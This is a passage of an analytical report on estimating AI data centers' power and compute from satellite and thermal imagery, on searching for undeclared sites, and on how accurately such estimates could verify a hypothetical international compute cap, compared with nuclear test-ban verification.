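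For six sites with no known capacity, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate it from floor area, climate and grid region. When they tested the model on sites in types of climate it hadn't been trained on, its typical error was 27 MW, compared with an average capacity of 40 MW. Floor area is therefore a poor substitute for observing the cooling or power equipment directly. These errors have little effect on the total, which changes by only about 1% when the six sites are left out.

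The load factor matters much more. Guidi and colleagues had no meter readings, so they calculated the total for four possible values:

| Load factor | Basis | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Conventional servers, site sized for the manufacturer's rated power | 68 TWh |
| 0.58 (central case) | Conventional servers, site sized for the highest measured power | 82 TWh |
| 0.663 | Average load of the servers, applied to the whole site | 93 TWh |
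| 0.70 | Sites that do a lot of AI training | 99 TWh |

The value of 0.663 comes from a national laboratory's estimate that servers run at full power 48.8% of the time and use 34.2% of full power the rest of the time. Guidi and colleagues think this value is probably too high for a whole site. Owners size electrical equipment for the hottest days and add a safety margin and room for more servers, so a site usually draws a smaller share of its capacity than its servers draw of their full power.

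A second calculation, based on the PUE expected in each region's climate, gave an average load factor of 0.59. The study describes this as an independent check on its central value of 0.58. But both values depend on the same laboratory's figures for servers, and the second also assumes that sites have 30% more capacity than they need. Assuming 20% instead would give 0.64. The close match therefore only modestly supports 0.58.

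The highest total is about 1.46 times the lowest, and the whole difference comes from the load factor. Adding more sites wouldn't narrow this range, because each total applies the same load factor to every site, so any error in it affects them all in the same direction. Errors in the capacity of individual sites would partly cancel out across the 403 sites.

The version that *Nature Sustainability* published in November 2026 has the same electricity range as the preprint. However, the carbon dioxide figure in Brownstein's announcement is 25.7 million tonnes, well below the preprint's 37 to 54 million.

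### What a few images can miss

A satellite image records a site for a fraction of a second, but annual electricity use depends on the load in every hour of the year. Epoch AI's entry for Horinger lists seven high-resolution images of a campus under construction since October 2023. Seven images are enough to follow the building work, but even if each came with an exact meter reading, they would give only a small sample of the load.

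For a load that typically varies by 15% around its average, nine readings at random times would leave a typical error of 5%.

Satellite images sample the year unevenly, because many satellites pass over at about the same local time every day and clouds rule out some days altogether. Suppose a site's servers draw a steady 50 MW, while cooling and other overhead adds 5 MW on winter nights and 15 MW on summer afternoons. Facility power then ranges from 55 to 65 MW. If the yearly average is 59 MW, an estimate based only on images from sunny summer afternoons would be about 10% too high, however many images were used. An analyst could correct some of this error using weather records, since cooling responds fairly predictably to temperature and humidity.

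The computing load is harder to predict. Training a large AI model keeps thousands of chips working together, often for weeks, so the load can be high and steady. It drops when a fault stops the run or while the owner prepares the next one. Suppose a site draws 80 MW for three weeks and 30 MW for the fourth. Its average is 67.5 MW, but most single readings would be 19% above that, and the rest would be less than half of it.

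Electricity use for inference, which means using a finished model to answer requests, tends to rise and fall with users' daily activity. If a site's load varies smoothly between 50 MW at night and 80 MW in the afternoon, a single reading could be up to 23% away from the average of 65 MW. Averaging two readings taken twelve hours apart, such as those from HotSat-2's noon and midnight passes, would largely cancel this error. The daily swing is smaller if the site serves several time zones or the owner schedules other work at night.

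Outsiders often don't know whether a site trains AI models or runs conventional servers, and many sites do both. Guidi and colleagues cite load factors of 0.62 to 0.75 for AI training sites and 0.48 to 0.58 for conventional servers. These figures come from modeling rather than published meter readings.

### An illustrative error budget

Average power draw is capacity times load factor, so a simple calculation can combine their errors. The ranges below are illustrative. Only the first comes from an analysis of actual estimates, and the second is an assumption about an established AI site.

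| Term | Range that holds in 80% of cases | Error factor | Share of the combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity | Estimate divided or multiplied by 1.4 | 1.40 | 73% |
| Load factor | 0.6 to 0.9, with a midpoint of 0.73 | 1.22 | 27% |
| Average power draw | | 1.48 | 100% |

Because these are multiplicative errors, the midpoint of the load factor is √(0.6 × 0.9), and the error factors combine through their logarithms:

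**ln(combined factor) = √[(ln 1.40)² + (ln 1.22)²] ≈ 0.39**

This gives a combined factor of about 1.5. For a site with an estimated capacity of 100 MW, the best estimate of its average draw would be 73 MW, with an 80% range of about 50 to 109 MW. The range extends above 100 MW because the true capacity could be higher than the estimate.

Also allowing for uncertainty in PUE would raise the combined error factor only from 1.48 to 1.49, because a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4 has an error factor of 1.08.

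Whether the two errors are independent matters more. An owner who installs cooling well ahead of demand may have many spare units and many empty racks, and the analyst would then overestimate both the capacity and the load factor. If the two errors always went in the same direction, the error factors would multiply to about 1.7.

Better thermal data would mainly shrink the load-factor term, because they can help show which cooling equipment is running. At an established site, this wouldn't improve the result much:

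| Improvement | Combined error factor |
|---|---|
| None | 1.48 |
| Thermal data halve the load-factor error | 1.42 |
| Thermal data give the load factor exactly | 1.40 |
| Permits or chip counts reduce the capacity factor to 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Both the first and the third improvement | 1.19 |

Knowing the load factor perfectly would not reduce the error in the capacity estimate. A good permit or a reliable chip count would improve the electricity estimate more. A thermal method that measured total heat directly would avoid this problem because it would not need a capacity estimate, but no one has shown that this works for a data center.

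Thermal data would be much more valuable at a new or partly empty site. If the load factor could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, the combined error factor would be about 2.3, and most of the uncertainty would come from the load. Finding that half the halls were cold could rule out much of that load range.

The load factor also has to match the capacity figure. Epoch AI's 170 MW for Horinger already excludes the racks it assumes are empty. Multiplying it by Guidi and colleagues' 0.58 would subtract some of the unused space twice, because their figure allows for room that owners leave for future servers. The factor should reflect only how heavily the installed servers are used. Using the illustrative range of 0.6 to 0.9, the three buildings' servers would draw about 125 MW on average, with an 80% range of 84 to 185 MW. That range would equal 0.7 to 1.6 TWh over a full year, without including electricity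 for cooling or allowing for error in the assumed rack occupancy.

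## Could satellites find a large data center that was never declared?

All the estimates so far are for sites whose locations the analyst already knows, so a check for undeclared data centers has to begin with a search. Missing a site is also a worse error than misjudging its size, because an analyst who underestimates a 500 MW campus by 30% still counts 350 MW of it.

### Searching a whole country

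China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. One sharp picture of the entire country would therefore cost at least $144 million and, at 50 centimeters per pixel, contain 38 trillion pixels to examine. Sharp thermal images are even less suited to a search, because a HotSat-2 scene covers only about 16 square kilometers and it would take about 600,000 scenes to cover China.

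A cheaper search would start with the free images from Sentinel-2, which have 10-meter pixels. A large data center is easy to see at that resolution. Khazna, a data-center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman with a footprint of 100,000 square meters, which would fill 1,000 pixels.

The time between images matters much less for finding a data center than for measuring its electricity use, because the building stays where it is. If construction takes a year, the two Sentinel-2 satellites pass over the site about 73 times, and a few clear images are enough to show a new roof.

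It is much harder to tell what the new building is for. A picture of the Ajman site from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units near a power station. The Federation's analyst could interpret these correctly because Khazna had since announced what it was building. At the time, they could have been the start of a warehouse or a factory. A Sentinel-2 image from October 14, the day before the announcement, shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground, which are common to most large building projects. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* uses Sentinel-2 to study how much greenery such projects remove, but it also starts from data centers whose locations are known.

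Even a finished data hall can look like a warehouse, since both are large buildings with flat, pale roofs. The Federation suggests looking at the building's edges. If only trucks and loading areas are visible there, it is probably a warehouse.

### How analysts find sites now

Epoch AI's researchers usually start by searching company announcements, news, social media and other databases for clues to a data center's location. They learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times, and of the Goodnight data center from a report by Aterio, a data company.

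If the text gives only a city or county, the researchers search the area by eye in Google Earth and Sentinel-2 images. At Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi, they first noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. The county covers roughly 1,900 square kilometers, about one five-thousandth of the area of China. If they can't find a site in the images, they go back to text sources and often find a more precise address, for example in a permit.

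While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft by accident. This suggests that a trained analyst looking at the right few square kilometers will notice a data center without being told about it. However, an analyst searching New Albany already had good reason to expect data centers there.

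To confirm a candidate, Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Factories may have any one of these, but all three together are much less common. A bitcoin mine can still be mistaken for an AI site with few backup generators, and an Amazon data center can be missed because the company's standard buildings lack obvious outdoor fans.

### Searching with software

Software could do the first pass over a country much faster than people. Researchers usually score such programs with two measures, which *CI-dataset and DetDSCI methodology* (2021) uses for a detector of airports and electrical substations:

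**Precision = correct detections / all detections**

**Recall = correct detections / all the real objects in the images**

No published program seems to report either figure for data centers. The Federation describes automated detection of data centers as "primarily conceptual at present", because it would require many training images and a model that can tell data centers from other industrial buildings.

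Results for other objects give some idea of how well satellites might find data centers. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) reports a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.90 for fracking wells in sharp commercial images. Recall fell only to 0.88 with free Sentinel-2 images. Data centers may be harder to detect because they probably look less alike than fracking wells do.

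Precision in a test may also be a poor guide to precision in a real search, because it depends on how rare the objects are. Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, of which 95 are declared AI data centers and 5 are undeclared ones. A program flags 90% of the data centers and, by mistake, 1% of the other buildings:

| | Number of buildings | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centers | 95 | About 86 |
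| Undeclared data centers | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Other buildings | 99,900 | 999 |

Only about 8% of the flagged buildings would be data centers. After removing the declared ones, an analyst would have about a thousand candidates left and would expect four or five of them to be undeclared data centers.

Low precision mostly wastes money and analysts' time. The Federation puts the price of a recent sharp image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, so checking a thousand candidates might cost a few million dollars, far less than photographing all of China. Low recall is more serious because nobody takes a second look at a building the program didn't flag.

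### What Epoch AI's coverage measures

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide on November 6, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. It compares the capacity at the sites in the database with the total from its chip sales data. The interval is wide partly because both figures are estimates.

Some of the other 55% may be visible in satellite images that nobody has examined, because Epoch AI chooses which sites to work on. It mostly prioritizes the largest, though it accepts smaller ones outside the United States for balance, and it generally leaves out sites that started operating before 2024. Many sites under 100 MW are missing, and Epoch AI thinks they could add up to a significant amount of computing capacity.

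Coverage has also risen quickly, from only about 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Satellite cameras didn't improve enough in that time to explain a threefold increase, so most of it must have other causes. Epoch AI added sites, and some that it already knew about grew much larger. Colossus 2, for example, roughly quadrupled its estimated IT power between January and June 2026. The two percentages also may not be exactly comparable, because the earlier one was a share of the computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered, and some delivered chips haven't been installed yet.

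The 45% figure gives large sites more weight, so it is not a searcher's chance of finding a given data center. If a country had 20 sites of 500 MW and 400 sites of 25 MW, all with the same type of chip, a database of the 20 large ones would cover half the computing capacity but less than 5% of the sites. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database also belong to companies that announced them, applied for permits or attracted reporters, and an undeclared site might leave none of those traces.

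Coverage in China better indicates what happens when public documents are scarce. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that displays Epoch AI's data, counts 3 Chinese sites out of 86 and attributes the small number to the limits of open sources. By contrast, *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the commercial intelligence company Strider, describes a national network of more than 250 AI data centers under development.

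But most of those 250 may be too small for Epoch AI to include. Strider also gives a national target of 105 exaflops, or 105 billion billion calculations per second, by 2025. If 250 sites shared that equally, each would need only a few hundred of Nvidia's H100 processors, an AI chip introduced in 2022, and would probably use less than 1 MW. Strider may also count separately some buildings that Epoch AI would group as one data center because they have the same owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart. So the comparison is poor evidence that Epoch AI has missed hundreds of large Chinese campuses, though it may have missed some.

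### The disagreement about detection

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose satellites as one of ten ways to detect unauthorized AI training or data centers. They suggest that sharp images could reveal specialized cooling units and the movement of computing equipment, and that software could help identify suspicious sites. They consider infrared images "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers because the heat from AI chips is hard to mask.

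The two precedents cited for satellite monitoring show that images are useful once analysts know where to look, but neither involves searching a country. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to evaluate what governments tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. The Open Nuclear Network, a research group, found new tunneling at Lop Nur, which was already well known as China's nuclear test site.

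A large data center can't avoid releasing heat, but many other industrial buildings are warm too, which weakens the argument that heat would reveal an undeclared one. Even the reactor building at Yongbyon, a known site, reportedly stopped looking warm in late 2025. An analyst searching for an undeclared data center would have to notice a faint signal without knowing which building to watch.

Wasil and colleagues write that no single method is foolproof and want to combine satellites with evidence from whistleblowers, customs records, financial records and energy monitoring.

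Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that satellite images reveal little about a site's chips or power use. Their argument is mainly about what images show once a site has been found, but it still matters for detection because an agreement on AI would probably limit AI computing rather than buildings. An undeclared hall full of ordinary web servers might not break such an agreement, and from above it could look much like a hall full of AI chips.

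The Federation's 2026 reply emphasizes that images can independently verify construction. Its best example is Ajman, where Khazna announced on April 21, 2025, that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows large parts of the foundations still missing, and what appear to be the steel supports were only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped. It first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then in April 2025 gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase alone.

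The Federation thinks that identifying even very large data centers "from scratch" may not be feasible, because the buildings can be too generic. This may be a little too pessimistic. The accidental finds in New Albany suggest that the equipment around the buildings is often distinctive. For large sites with outdoor cooling, the amount of land to search is probably a bigger obstacle than recognizing the equipment.

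Some undeclared data centers would be harder to find. The Federation's study concentrates on data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and have no distinctive features. In a heavy industrial area, a substation or a warm roof could belong to many other kinds of facility. A site that sends its heat to a lake or river may have few outdoor fans, and an underground one has no data-hall roof to see. Sharper cameras would help only a little in these cases, and a search would depend much more on other evidence.

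### How likely is detection?

No one appears to have published a measured probability that satellites would find an undeclared data center. A simple estimate would need at least two numbers:

**Chance of detection = chance that the search flags the site × chance that an analyst then recognizes it**

Software flagged 88% of fracking wells in Sentinel-2 images. If it flagged the same share of large data centers, and analysts recognized 80% of those, the search would find about 70%. The 80% is a guess, and data centers may be easier or harder to flag than wells. Repeating the search wouldn't necessarily find the rest. A building without visible fans looks much the same in every image, so analysts who failed to recognize it once would probably fail again.

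The existing estimates cover several methods together. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that a combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" that a training operation spread across many places stayed secret. MIRI advocates an international halt to advanced AI development. Its judgment is about a whole system of enforcement, so it can't be used as a detection rate for satellites.

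In a plan for a US–Chinese agreement, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Most would be in giant data centers that are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and the governments would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. The estimate is for chips rather than sites, and it assumes access that an outside analyst with satellite images wouldn't have.

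The missing 1.5% could still be a lot of computing power. If the world had 30 gigawatts of AI computing, the missing chips could use 450 MW, nearly as much as Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in April 2026. That many chips would be a relatively good target for a satellite search if they were all on one campus with outdoor cooling, but if they were spread across many small sites, most of the sites would be below the size that the Federation thinks images are suited to.

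Governments may be able to do better than these public estimates suggest, since they have their own satellites and can combine images with secret intelligence. But IFP, a US think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies "develop and operationalize" ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation, which suggests that IFP doesn't consider the agencies' current abilities sufficient.

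## Is that accuracy enough to verify a cap on AI compute?

Before governments could use an estimate of a site's power to judge whether the site breaks an agreement, they would have to decide how often they can tolerate accusing a compliant site (the false-alarm rate), how sure they want to be of catching a violation, and how large a violation must be to matter. Unless the estimates improve, tightening one of these requirements means loosening another.

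Deciding how much accuracy is enough is partly political. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from seismologists.

No compute cap appears to be in force, and there is no clear public sign that governments are negotiating one. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government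 has explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). US export controls restrict which AI chips China can buy, but they are one-sided and do not limit its total compute. The calculations below therefore use a hypothetical cap.

### Testing one site against its cap

Suppose an agreement limits a site to 100 MW. If the verifier flagged every estimate above 100 MW, it would wrongly flag half of the sites that were exactly at the limit, because an unbiased estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The verifier therefore needs to allow a margin above the limit, and the size of that margin depends on the error in the estimates.

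Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases. If the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve, 80% of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so:

**Log standard deviation = ln(1.4) / 1.28 ≈ 0.263**

Only 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. For a false-alarm rate of 5% at a site exactly at its cap, the verifier can therefore flag only estimates above:

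**Cap × e^(1.645 × 0.263) ≈ 1.54 × cap**

To be caught 95% of the time, a violator has to be far enough above that line that only 5% of estimates fall below it. That takes another 1.645 standard deviations:

**Cap × e^(2 × 1.645 × 0.263) ≈ 2.4 × cap**

So the verifier would ignore estimates up to 154 MW and could reliably catch only sites of about 237 MW or more. The table repeats the calculation for average power draw, using the error factor of about 1.5 from the illustrative error budget, and for a much more accurate estimate, usually within 10%.

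| Quantity | Error factor (80% of cases) | Flag estimates above | Violation caught 95% of the time | Chance of catching a site at 1.5 times its cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity | 1.4 | 1.54 × cap | 2.4 × cap | 46% |
| Average power draw | 1.5 | 1.7 × cap | 2.8 × cap | 36% |
| Either, with a 10% error | 1.1 | 1.13 × cap | 1.28 × cap | Almost 100% |

A site running 50% over the cap would escape notice more than half the time. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would make violations even harder to detect. The verifier could then flag only estimates above 1.84 times the cap, and a site would have to reach 2.8 times the cap to be caught reliably.

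False alarms are rarer at sites that stay well below the cap. A site at 80% of its cap has only about a 0.6% chance of being flagged under the 5% rule. A cautious owner could leave that much room, though an owner who has paid for 100 MW of equipment may not want to.

The calculation probably understates the number of false alarms because it depends on the tails of the error distribution, which are poorly known. Seismology has the same problem. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1988) warns that a bell curve describes the middle of the errors reasonably well but the tails badly. If a cap had applied to Fairwater, Epoch AI's misidentification of cooling units there would have made the site appear to be in flagrant violation.

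### Adding up a hundred sites

A cap might instead apply to a country's total. This would help to the extent that the errors at different sites were independent.

Take a country with 100 declared sites of 100 MW each and a national cap of 10 GW. With independent errors, the total would have a typical error of under 3%. (Adding the estimates also makes the total about 3.5% too high, because an overestimate by a factor of 1.4 adds 40 MW and the matching underestimate removes only 29. The verifier can correct for this.) An error that all the sites share would not shrink. Applied to the 100 sites, the earlier formula for correlated errors gives:

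| Correlation between sites' errors | Flag totals above | Total caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10.4 GW | 10.9 GW |
| 0.1 | 11.5 GW | 13.3 GW |
| 0.5 | 13.6 GW | 18.5 GW |
| 1 (fully shared) | 15.4 GW | 23.7 GW |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors at different sites more than triples the excess a country could hide, from 0.9 to 3.3 GW. Nobody has measured this correlation for data centers, but it is unlikely to be zero. If Chinese chillers differ systematically from the products behind Epoch AI's formula, the estimates for all Chinese sites that use them will be off in the same direction.

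A national total is also a poor way to catch one large violator. If one of the 100 sites doubled its power, the total would rise by only 1%, well within the error in the best row of the table. A verifier would need to test individual sites as well as the total, and the total would still leave out any site that nobody had declared or found.

### From megawatts to compute

Power is only a stand-in for what a compute cap is meant to limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity on 170 MW of IT power, or about 480 per megawatt, and that Google's Omaha site has 199,000 on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt. A verifier who measured both sites' power perfectly but assumed both used Huawei's chips would underestimate Omaha's computing capacity by over 40%.

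The ratio varies even more within Omaha. Epoch AI gives every building there the same 79 MW, but assumes newer chips in the later ones. The differences between its successive totals give these figures for each building:

| Omaha building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents | Per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,400 |
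| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,100 |

Building 5 would have ten times the computing capacity of Building 1 on the same power. Epoch AI estimates these capacities partly from which chips were available and how efficient they are, and the projections for 2028 are especially uncertain. Still, it is hard to doubt that Building 5 would have more capacity, since newer chips usually do more calculations per unit of energy.

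Suppose the verifier knows only that a site's chips provide between 480 and 1,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the range between Horinger and Omaha's third building. Even a perfect reading of 170 MW could then mean anywhere from about 81,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents. If that range held in 80% of cases, the same test as before would reliably catch a violation only when a site had at least about four times the compute allowed by the cap. Adding the error in the capacity estimate raises that threshold to about five times.

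Wasil and colleagues suggest using the energy that reaches a data center to estimate how many calculations it performs, but acknowledge that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Judging by the figures from Omaha and Horinger, converting energy to calculations could cause a bigger error than estimating the power.

Knowing which chips a data center uses would remove most of this uncertainty, and there are fewer possibilities in China than in the United States. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under license, and they have ordered few, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times. Epoch AI thinks Horinger uses two versions of Huawei's Ascend 910. It expects computing capacity per megawatt there to fall to about 400 H100-equivalents by early 2028, so newer buildings don't always have more computing capacity per megawatt.

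The parties could avoid the conversion by capping power itself. But an owner could replace the chips in an old building and multiply its computing capacity without adding a fan or a transformer. To have the same effect, the cap would have to fall with each generation of chips, and the parties would have to agree on how far. Better training methods would also weaken the cap, since they let a developer get more capability from the same compute, as Daley points out.

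### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

Governments have already argued for years over a limit they could check only with estimates made from a distance. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons of explosive yield. Seismologists measured the waves from each explosion at distant stations, then converted their size into a yield using a formula based on past explosions of known yield.

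The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, expressed the uncertainty as a factor that holds in 95% of cases. The table converts the Office's figures to the 80% level used for data centers and applies the same test, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection.

| Method | Factor, 95% of cases | Factor, 80% of cases | Flag estimates above | Test caught 95% of the time |
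|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice in the 1980s | 2 | 1.57 | 268 kt | 480 kt |
| Several kinds of seismic wave combined | 1.5 | 1.30 | 211 kt | 296 kt |
| Same, with a calibrated test site | 1.3 | 1.19 | 187 kt | 233 kt |

On this scale, Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 for a data center's capacity is better than the usual practice of the 1980s but worse than what most seismologists thought newer methods could achieve. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a factor of 2 as adequate. The factor then described a 90% range, so the accuracy they accepted was even lower. The administrations reasoned that sustained testing above the limit would show up, and that an occasional test slightly above it would bring little military advantage.

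The larger problem was a shared bias. The United States had based its formula mainly on its own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well, so an explosion there looked much larger than the same explosion in Nevada. US seismologists had known about this kind of effect since the mid-1960s, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska.

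When the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring center reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration complained privately to Moscow. In 1977 a scientific panel conceded that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. During the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

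The evidence for the charge of Soviet cheating was poor. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that the same methods put about as many American tests above it. Random error would produce this result if both countries tested up to the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also attributed the claims of cheating to a failure to account for the geology.

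*Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, judged that distant seismic stations couldn't estimate yields accurately enough to verify the treaty. By the calculation above, a verifier whose estimates were uncertain by a factor of 2 would usually miss a 200-kiloton test, so the lack of clear violations was weak evidence of compliance. The inability to verify compliance wasn't evidence of cheating either, but in 1988 the director of the US arms control agency came close to treating it as such. He told Congress that he called violations likely because the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

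Calibration could have removed most of the bias much earlier. The treaty's original protocol required each country to share the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The US Senate held up ratification, partly because it doubted the yield estimates. The two governments exchanged the data in 1988. That year they also measured explosions at each other's test sites with CORRTEX, a method in which the shock wave crushes a cable in a hole about ten meters from the explosion. CORRTEX had a stated uncertainty of a factor of 1.3, about what the Office of Technology Assessment expected from seismic methods at a calibrated site.

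On-site measurement left some ambiguity. At the American test, CORRTEX reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the 150-kiloton limit, while Soviet seismic equipment gave 140. The US government said the yield was clearly below 150, which was well within CORRTEX's uncertainty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet Dec 2024* says the success of the joint experiments led to the treaty's ratification in December 1990.

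Van der Vink and Paine think the dispute lasted so long because US officials who wanted to continue testing exaggerated the uncertainty. Their account is critical of US policy throughout, and van der Vink also directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so the two sources shouldn't count as independent confirmation. But the size of the panel's correction and the similar results for American tests are facts regardless of anyone's motives.

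The comparison makes data-center estimates look better than they are in one way. Part of the error in a seismic estimate changes with every explosion, so a country that cheated repeatedly would risk detection anew each time. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that three 300-kiloton tests had about a 1 in 64,000 chance of all appearing to be 150 kilotons or less. A data center's chillers stay the same, so a second image repeats most of the error in the first.

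A data-center owner could also exploit this, whereas a country planning a nuclear test couldn't know whether the random error would help it. The owner knows how much power its equipment can use and, if the verifier's method is public, can apply that method to its own site. It could then favor cooling units whose capacity the formula underestimates. This is a reason to keep some details of a verification method secret, even though outside researchers couldn't then check those details.

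### What cooperation would add

Governments could make satellite estimates much more accurate by sharing information about the sites. The simplest step would be a *declared equipment list* that gives the model and number of every chiller, cooling tower, transformer and generator. The verifier could then use the manufacturers' ratings instead of guessing capacity from fan sizes, and use images to check that the number and type of units match the list. If this reduced the capacity error to a factor of 1.15, the figure assumed earlier for good permits or chip counts, the verifier could reliably detect a site running at 1.43 times its cap. To verify a compute cap, the list would also have to include the chips, which the verifier couldn't confirm from images.

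*Calibration visits* would work much as they did for nuclear tests. Inspectors could compare the equipment with the list and measure the site's power at several known loads. If the satellite estimate was 20% too low, the verifier could correct later estimates for that site, and perhaps for others with the same design.

After such a visit, inspectors would mostly need images to detect changes, which is much easier than estimating capacity from scratch. If they have established that 60 chillers can support 100 MW, and an image then shows 12 more of the same model, the site's cooling capacity has probably grown by 20%. This estimate would be less reliable if the owner ran the chillers with warmer liquid or faster fans, and it would not account for new chips in existing racks.

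*Shared meter readings* would give actual electricity use, the quantity satellites estimate worst. A meter is far more accurate than any satellite estimate, so the main concern would be tampering or power that bypasses the meter. Satellite images could reveal an undeclared power line or a new row of turbines if the analyst also looks outside the site's fence, where Colossus 2's turbines were. Thermal images might also show halls running when the owner reported almost no load.

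Satellite estimates would be a weak check on small under-reporting of electricity use. If estimates of power draw have an error factor of 1.5, a verifier could reliably detect under-reporting only when true use was about 2.8 times the reported figure, the same ratio as for detecting a breach of a cap. Calibrating thermal images against a site's own meter should lower that ratio, but nobody has shown by how much.

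Metering a site at its boundary resembles *perimeter monitoring*, in which inspectors watch only what enters and leaves a facility. *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (Göttsche and Glaser, 2021) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union used perimeter monitoring at two missile factories under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. This method keeps inspectors away from the most sensitive areas, which would matter to an AI company.

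Even so, owners may refuse to share the readings. Göttsche and Glaser report that operators of nuclear reprocessing plants have been reluctant to share daily or hourly data on their emissions of krypton-85, a radioactive gas, even though the data could help detect secret reprocessing plants. Electricity data may be just as sensitive. Daley warns that a series of seemingly harmless reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its computers are and when it is preparing a new model.

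Monthly totals would expose less than hourly readings, but they can't be matched with a single image. The owner could instead record its load every few minutes and hand over only the readings for times the verifier chose afterward. A few dozen readings a year would be enough to compare with clear images, and the owner couldn't know in advance when it had to look idle. The records would need protection against later changes.

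### Estimates as a trigger for inspection

The false-alarm rate that governments can accept depends on what happens after a site is flagged. If flagging leads to a public accusation or sanctions, even 5% is high. If it leads to a request for documents and then a visit, a higher rate may be reasonable, because inspectors can clear a site that has complied.

Take 100 sites, of which 95 are exactly at their caps and 5 have twice the capacity they are allowed. With an error factor of 1.4:

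| False-alarm rate | Flag estimates above | Compliant sites flagged | Violators flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.54 × cap | About 5 | About 4 |
| 20% | 1.25 × cap | 19 | Almost 5 |

Under the 5% rule, more than half of all accusations would be false. The same rule would work quite well for choosing which sites to visit, since inspectors would find about four of the five violators in nine visits instead of a hundred. The 20% rule would take about 24 visits and usually find all five. It would also make smaller violations riskier, because a site at 1.5 times its cap would have a 76% chance of a visit.

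Satellites could often provide this warning early, because cooling equipment and substations appear months before a large site runs at full power. Inspectors might then arrive before anyone had used the extra capacity. Daley argues that detecting a prohibited training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model provides information but no warning. A rough early estimate therefore has an advantage over an accurate one that arrives a year later.

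In Daley's hypothetical agreement, inspectors would request access to a site when evidence suggested a violation, and the parties would decide in advance what counts as a serious breach. The nuclear treaties similarly allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches of the 150-kiloton limit each year, a provision officials called the "whoops" clause.

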